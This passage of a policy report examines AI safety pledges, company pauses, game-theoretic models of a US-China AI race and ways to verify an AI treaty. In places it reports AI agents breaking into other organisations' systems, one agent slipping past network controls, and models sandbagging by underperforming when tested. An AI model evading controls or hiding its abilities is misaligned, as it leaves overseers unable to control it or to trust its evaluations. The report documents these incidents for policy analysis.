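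Chinese testing is growing too, but outsiders learn little from it. In 2025 CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, assessed fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two of them high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute anonymised most of the results, so users cannot tell which two. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking skills without publishing the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in September 2026. A framework would call for this kind of caution, but Zhipu did not have one.

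### Separating a pledge's effect from other causes

A company that tests its models after signing a pledge may be doing so because of the pledge, or because customers, insurers or its own engineers want the tests. In the White House study, all sixteen companies kept the promise to report what their models can do, but they would want to advertise that anyway. They scored 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because half of them don't produce either.

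Companies also choose whether to sign. The first seven to make the White House commitments averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the first group's higher average reflects those existing practices rather than an effect of signing early.

Researchers cannot assign pledges to companies at random, so the nearest substitute would be to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after the Seoul summit. This is nearly impossible in the United States because almost every leading developer signed. China has both signatories and non-signatories, and the two groups look the same on safety frameworks.

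The timing is better evidence for the defenders. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in early February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived, and xAI published a draft. Four rivals would hardly have done this in the same few days without a shared deadline. The Seoul text therefore very probably affected when these companies published, and perhaps whether some published at all, but it is much harder to say whether it changed what their engineers did.

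Wang and colleagues propose that signatories report, for example six months after making a pledge, what they did to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway. A company could name a test it added or a release it postponed. The company's account would be self-serving, but former employees or auditors could contradict specific claims.

### When a promise became costly

A company keeping a promise to its own disadvantage would be good evidence that promises matter. In the clearest case so far, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One of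 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The institute found the same pattern at three other companies. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies which measure risk relative to their rivals could lower standards together.

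Such clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which all four companies promised to stop when safeguards fail, with no exception for competitors. There is a respectable argument for the clauses, because if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the frontier may become no safer and the careful company loses its influence over it. But nobody has the authority to declare a breach of the Seoul text, so the companies could rewrite their policies without answering to the governments that had hosted the summit.

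Companies did pause some work later in the year, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems:

- OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
- Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
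- OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent had slipped past its network controls, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

None of these pauses can be traced to a summit or UN text. Incidents explain them better, and Anthropic's pause came six months after it dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI's own framework may have contributed to its pause. According to Reuters, the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "critical", the framework's top level of cyber risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. But OpenAI had introduced the framework before the Seoul summit, so the summit deserves little credit for the pause.

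### Institutes, joint tests and laws

The forums have had a clearer effect on governments. The British and American safety institutes date from the week of the Bletchley summit, but Britain already had a taskforce on frontier models, so the summit probably sped up and enlarged existing work. The Seoul summit probably made more difference, because the international network of institutes might not have formed without it.

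These institutes gained a level of access to AI models that officials had not had before. Of the sixteen companies in the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and both shared it through agreements with the American institute. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, much as the Bletchley testing plan had proposed.

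In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out whether separate laboratories would get comparable results. Later exercises added AI agents and more languages.

But the testers cannot delay a release, and they may see a model late. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. At OpenAI, outside testing ended only after broad use inside the company. A dangerous agent could therefore have been operating on the company's own systems before any outsider finished examining it.

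China remains outside the network, though some of its experts want closer links. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a national standards group, has called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Specialists already have some contact. Two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the Seoul frameworks contributed to the World Internet Conference's 2026 report, as did staff of Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax.

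#### From frameworks to law

The defenders' best evidence may be that legislators now require safety frameworks, which were voluntary under the Seoul pledges. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York has passed a similar law, and Illinois has passed one that also requires independent audits.

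These laws require frameworks, a type of document that Anthropic invented before the Seoul summit and that the summit helped to spread. None of them makes the Seoul text itself binding. Legislators might have copied Anthropic's policy even without the summit. But after twelve companies had published frameworks, the industry could not easily claim that the requirement was impractical. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that China make frameworks compulsory too, and argue that the documents would fit its existing system for emergencies.

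Legal force also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking their own. California's law does not prevent this, because each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

Hosting a summit has not committed governments to legislate. Britain's government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models and had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote a year later. There is even less to test in the UN texts, which contain no company pledges and ask governments for few specific actions. Only the creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue can be traced to those texts with confidence.

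### Information and pace

Most of the effects that can plausibly be traced to the summits are improvements in what outsiders know about AI companies and their models. Twelve companies have publicly explained how they think about severe risks, two governments have examined models before release, and researchers can compare the companies' frameworks. Outsiders could also see companies retreat from their pause commitments because those commitments were in writing.

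The pledges would slow development only if a company delayed or abandoned a model because of a threshold that it would not otherwise have set. There is no public case of this. Agents have kept improving quickly, but the pledges could still have had a small effect, since nobody knows how fast agents would have improved without them.

Better safety information does not necessarily slow AI development, because a published safety test can reassure customers and help a company sell its model sooner. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained of "safety-washing", in which companies present a product as safer than its rivals although the largest risks are much the same.

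A government can act much faster by using its legal powers than by making a pledge. In June 2026, according to the institute, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The suspension stopped people from using one model but did not slow the development of the next. Even so, it was a more direct intervention than any government has made on the basis of a summit text.

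Anthropic and OpenAI both said in the same month that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but neither offered to go first. Their condition was that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify, which no company or summit host can bring about alone.

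## Whether both countries would gain from restraint

Anthropic and OpenAI would pause only if their rivals stopped too. Whether governments would want such a deal depends on how each weighs the gains from winning against the danger of racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two kinds of contest that look alike to an outside observer.

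In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will.

In an assurance game, a forum can help just by giving each side good reason to trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that trusts its rival still gains by cheating, so the forum would also have to reduce the benefit of racing.

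### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a country scores 50 if the two stay level, 80 if it alone leads, 20 if it falls behind and 0 in a catastrophe. If neither races, there is no catastrophe. If one races, the chance of catastrophe is p, and if both race, it is q. Two racers that avoid catastrophe end up level. A country's average score is then:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
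|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 50 | 20 × (1 − p) |
| This country races | 80 × (1 − p) | 50 × (1 − q) |

In the first case the risk is low, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. If its rival restrains itself, a country scores 80 × 0.9 = 72 by racing and 50 by restraining itself. If its rival races, it scores 50 × 0.8 = 40 by racing and 20 × 0.9 = 18 by restraining itself. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and score 40 although both could have scored 50.

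If the risks rise to p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, racing against a rival that restrains scores 80 × 0.6 = 48, slightly less than the 50 for restraint. Against a rival that races, racing scores 50 × 0.5 = 25 and restraint only 20 × 0.6 = 12. Each country now does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint when p exceeds 0.375, the point where 80 × (1 − p) = 50.

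How sure must a country be of its rival before it holds back? Let r be the probability that the rival restrains:

- Restraint scores 50r + 12(1 − r) = 12 + 38r.
- Racing scores 48r + 25(1 − r) = 25 + 23r.
- Restraint is better when 15r > 13, so r must exceed about 0.87.

Each country must therefore be about 87% sure that the other will hold back, because holding back gains it only 2 points if the other does the same and loses it 13 if the other does not. The required confidence falls when the danger is greater. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, it is 28%.

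#### What shared risk assessment and verification change

Restraint is possible only if both governments see the danger. If Washington believes the low figures and Beijing the high ones, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects this, compares 25 with 12, and races too. Restraint would become possible if Beijing persuaded Washington of the high figures, but not if the two agreed on the low ones, because each would then do better by racing.

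In an assurance game, verification helps by raising r. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back does not by itself remove the temptation to race, since racing against a restrained rival scores 72 and mutual restraint scores 50. Verification helps in that case only if it reveals cheating soon enough for the rival to respond. Suppose a cheat scores 72 if undetected and 40 if the rival detects the cheating in time to catch up. If the chance of such detection is d, cheating scores 72 − 32d on average, which is below 50 when d is above about 0.69. An agreement could then hold even at low risk, if each side really would resume racing after detecting a cheat.

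### How much danger is enough

The best-known formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers how much safety the competitors give up but not whether they would rather stop. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

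If skill can vary by as much as a team could gain by abandoning safety, the model's formulas give two teams with full enmity a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows its own skill or its rival's. When both teams know both skills, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero without that information and to 42% with it. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the chance is 80%.

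The result on information is a problem for forums that want more openness between the United States and China. Exchanging test results shows which country is ahead, which in this model can make the leading country less careful. Verifying a limit shows whether the rival is keeping its promise, and a forum could seek that information without revealing much about who is ahead.

In later models, countries can choose restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND research organisation, describes a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The first country to develop it gains A and the second gains B. If either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one hurries, the other still comes first with probability x,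 which is below one half.

If both countries take their time, each has an even chance of finishing first and expects 0.5A + 0.5B, where A is the value of first place and B is the value of second. A country that hurries alone finishes first with probability 1 − x but also suffers a shared loss c, so it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Hurrying alone therefore changes its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. For example, if hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 60 points more than second, the gain before subtracting c is 12 points. If c is above 12, restraint is stable as long as each country can count on the other's restraint.

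Much depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates this for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 50% for mutual restraint to be stable. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough. The worked example above scores catastrophe at 0, only 20 points below falling behind. A government that scored it at −250 would hold back whatever its rival did, even with the low risks of 0.1 and 0.2. Against a restrained rival, restraint would score 50 and racing 47. Against a racing rival, restraint would score −7 and racing −10.

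One reader of the post objected that decision-makers may not see the stakes this way. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry, even at high risk.

#### How much trust is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of those who want America to race, and argue that three dangers make winning worth less. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power over their own country to endanger its democracy.

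They conclude that the race is an assurance game in which verification could be "far from perfect". In their example, a country scores 10 if both show restraint, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it shows restraint alone. (Their printed table matches these scores only if each pair of numbers lists the column player first.) With these scores, a country needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will show restraint, compared with 87% in the example above. The algebra is the same in both examples, so they are more optimistic because they think a country would gain little by racing alone.

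Katzke and Futerman's example of the opposite case is closer to how officials reason. In it, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government fears both outcomes equally, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

Unequal rivals are harder to reassure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, compare racing with a complete pause and assume that a racer that wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the two countries are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas give three ranges, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they consider:

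- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one country is ahead, it can choose to pause out of caution while the other races to overtake it. When the leader would win nine times out of ten at equal effort, this happens if losing control is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. So American restraint would not necessarily bring Chinese restraint, even if both governments judged the danger the same way. A smaller prize for the winner makes restraint by both more likely, because the country behind has less to gain from racing.

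The incentive to cooperate also depends on how close AGI seems. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives. If arrival seems far off, the ordinary benefits of cooperating in the meantime can outweigh the temptation to cheat. As arrival comes to seem imminent, those benefits count for less and the prize for more. By this reasoning, governments would find it easier to agree on limits well before they think either of them is about to win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

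### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, doubt that governments can rely on voluntary restraint. They warn that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

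Their alternative is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, a rival would disrupt the project. The rival could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Because each country expects this response, none tries. In the worked example, the threat makes a sole lead worth less than 80 points, because the leader can no longer expect to keep that lead. The strategy needs little trust, but each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it.

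In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that such attacks could escalate into war. They also point out that the arrangement would become more dangerous if developers protected their projects against hacking and sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the threat of attack is credible. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not risk nuclear war to stop it, and a rival's project may look harmless until late. But the three think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

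MAIM would also make the incident channel less useful. If both countries made sabotage a policy, the victim of an intrusion would have less reason to believe the other country's claim that it was an accident.

As an alternative to both racing and restraint, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, regardless of which country leads in AI. This would make falling behind less dangerous, which would also make restraint easier. If falling behind scored 30 instead of 20 in the high-risk example, each country would need to be 78% sure of the other's restraint instead of 87%.

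### Which game the two governments think they are in

American officials mostly talk as if the benefits of winning the AI race outweigh the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman noted at the time that the idea had had little influence on policy, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

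The American government recognises some danger. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A government that put the chance of catastrophe near 40% would surely demand more.

China's position is harder to read. Rendall and colleagues argue that it does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not yet see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-leads the World Internet Conference's AI programme and says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these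 actors probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this to argue against a moratorium. The announcement is good evidence of a large company's ambition, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping's government wants. A secret state programme would leave few public signs, though, so their absence is only modestly reassuring. A country can also increase the danger without aiming at superintelligence, by hurrying to build more capable agents for its factories and armed forces.

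The sources on both sides have commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme has official Chinese connections, and Leonard Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here. On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which benefit from looser rules.

On balance, it is well supported that China is competing hard for advanced AI, but unproven that it is racing specifically for superintelligence. How much it matters whether China is racing for superintelligence depends on the risk. In the low-risk example, the United States does better by racing even if China holds back, so proof of Chinese restraint would not change its choice. In the high-risk example, such proof would be decisive, and a false belief that China is racing could start the race that both countries fear. Rendall and colleagues worry about this because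 Beijing may feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that a race is under way.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the Bletchley Declaration, the new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But that evidence is old, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The incidents of 2026 may have raised concern again, but neither government has yet given up anything valuable because of them.

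Neither government therefore behaves as if it were in the high-risk assurance game. They may not even agree on which game they are in, since China says little about how it weighs the benefit of a lead against the risk of a catastrophe. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest first step would be a conversation about how each country sees the risks. In the example, this would mean comparing their estimates of p and q before negotiating over anything else.

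### Companies, other states and domestic politics

The example treats each country as a single player, but companies build the models, and they compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. A deal between governments would restrain these companies only if national law made them comply. Companies can also influence what officials believe about the prize, the danger and the rival country, so p and r partly result from lobbying.

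Other states matter more as the technology gets cheaper. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of these projects could compete at the frontier today, but better algorithms may eventually let developers build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware. A pact between Washington and Beijing would then leave some of the risk in place, and each government would ask whether its restraint was helping a third country catch up.

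Domestic politics could push the United States toward restraint or away from it. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Roussel and colleagues note that the party in power also competes with its opponents at home, with a presidential election every four years. It may prefer a visible success before the vote to a safer world afterwards. China therefore has to judge how likely the next president is to keep a promise made by this one. After the reversals of American policy since January 2025, it could reasonably put that chance well below 87%.

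## The case for a binding treaty and whether compliance could be checked

Supporters of a binding treaty think Washington and Beijing will hold back only if there are rules and each can check that the other is following them. In the high-risk example, each had to be about 87% sure that the other would hold back, and a summit declaration or an unwritten understanding provides far less certainty than that.

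### The argument for a treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the fullest case. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. With their figures, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, far above what governments accept from other technologies, such as nuclear power.
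2. No country can remove this danger alone. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years.
3. Voluntary promises give way when competition makes them costly, as the companies' pledges to pause did.
4. Rival governments will therefore stop only if a rule binds them all, each can check the others, and violators face consequences.

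The 10% figure summarizes opinions and is not a measurement, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. The idea of a binding treaty is as old as the summits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft published in the month of the Bletchley Park meeting, borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### Red lines, a slower pace or a ban

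#### Red lines on specific uses

The narrowest proposal would forbid only particular uses or behaviours of AI. Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025. In it, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Their examples included mass surveillance, letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

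The idea has some expert support in China. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report recommends that, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down.

Red lines would restrict countries the least, but a country could still rush to develop AI that stops just short of them. Some would also be very hard to check, since a few people with one computer could break a ban on using AI to design a biological weapon. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states can verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree even after five years of serious effort.

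#### A coordinated slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they think a slowdown may soon be necessary,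 but that no company can risk starting one alone.

IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their own AI research, but weaker evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It also called "pacing" a vague term and proposed a conditional version. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Under this proposal, progress could still be much faster than today.

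The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more drastic proposal called Plan A. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

#### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

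Scher and colleagues turned this demand into a draft agreement. It limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros), training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable in general. It requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The United States and China would form the initial executive council. The halt could last for decades.

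DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its R1 model. The draft treaty would let people keep using R1 but ban training another model on that scale.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Where a treaty sets its ceiling within that range largely determines how hard it would be to verify. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in about a month. Reaching 10²⁷ would take 100,000 of them about ten months.

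### How inspectors could check compliance

Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declarations are true and that they are complete. Baker and colleagues think several methods could each do both once fully developed, but many of the tools are still unbuilt or untested. Combining methods would let each make up for the others' weaknesses.

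| Method | Would detect | Would miss | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Large undeclared sites, diverted shipments | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Satellites and trade data now; a full chip registry needs more work | Size and location of military computing |
| Declarations and inspections | Extra chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites, work done between visits | Now | Site security, customers |
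| Evidence from hardware | Undeclared or oversized training runs | Anything run on chips outside the system | Several years | Code, data and the trained model |
| Model evaluations | Forbidden capabilities in a model that testers can use | Hidden models, concealed abilities, later changes | Partly ready | Dangerous capabilities, test questions |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Deliberate cheating of any kind | A small, loyal team | Now, but of unknown reliability | Business secrets, spies' sources |

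#### Counting chips and data centres

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at those factories could record every chip and follow it to its destination.

The chips already in use are the greater problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only 15%. They estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work.

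Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling found on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷, but would probably miss a site able to break the MIRI limit in a month. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government actively hides it.

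A chip can also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would not find a chip that its owner keeps offline. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines checks that governments could introduce within about a year under existing laws, using ideas from nuclear inspectors and the financial industry.

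#### Declarations and inspections

Each government would list its data centres, chips and large training runs, and foreign inspectors would visit to check the list. Ansari rates inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot show what happened between visits. A right to short-notice visits at suspicious sites would help inspectors find undeclared data centres, but a government might refuse a visit to a military site.

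Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors could stay in a data centre continuously until reliable sensors were available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a less intrusive approach, in which inspectors visit only the largest sites and open a few randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

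#### Evidence from the hardware

An inspector who sees a rack of busy chips cannot tell whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have proposed checking this roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, which identifies the copy without revealing its contents.
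2. Inspectors pick one interval at random and repeat that part of the training, using the declared code and data, on computers that both governments trust.
3. If the result does not match the next fingerprint, the declaration was false.
4. Power meters and other sensors show how much work the whole site did, and inspectors look for work that the declarations do not explain.

Suppose the sensors show 10,000 H100s busy for a month, but the declared work needed only 7,000. The other 3,000 could have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, three times the MIRI limit.

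The method has unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might design code and data to fool the repeat test. The computers that both sides would need to trust do not exist yet, and without them the developer would have to show its rival the model itself.

Meters built into the chips could leave less room for error, but would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. The H100 already counts its own calculations, but its designers did not protect the counters against an owner who wants to falsify them.

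#### Model evaluations

Evaluators give a model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected network, under controlled conditions. This is the only method that measures danger directly, whereas a count of calculations gives a rough indication. But a model may underperform when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and a developer can add capabilities after the test.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no measurement that experts everywhere would accept, whereas nuclear inspectors had more objective tests. Its example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the radiation from their warheads.

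#### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret project needs skilled people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide could contribute to frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, and a treaty could reward and protect anyone who reported a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready because they require no new technology. It is unclear how well these programmes would work, since an engineer in the United States or China who tells foreigners about a secret state project risks prison.

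Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. But to prove an accusation, they may have to reveal how they got their evidence, and governments often prefer to stay silent.

#### How long a working system would take

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began now, it would end in late 2031. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, the best verification tools would arrive years too late, and a treaty would have to begin with inspectors and simpler rules. The simplest rule is to switch a data centre off, because inspectors can confirm that chips have no power much more easily than they can work out what running chips are doing.

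Estimates of cost cover only parts of a system, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) shows why the total matters. In its model, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so two years later a secret project could close the same gap in under six months, and the other side would need much closer monitoring to detect it in time. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a pause is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. A treaty that also limited chip production should keep a pause worthwhile for longer, because a secret project would have fewer chips to draw on.

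### What the nuclear and ozone treaties suggest

The table covers four agreements that rivals or competing producers managed to reach.

| Agreement | Host of the talks | Who had to agree first | Duration of the talks | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
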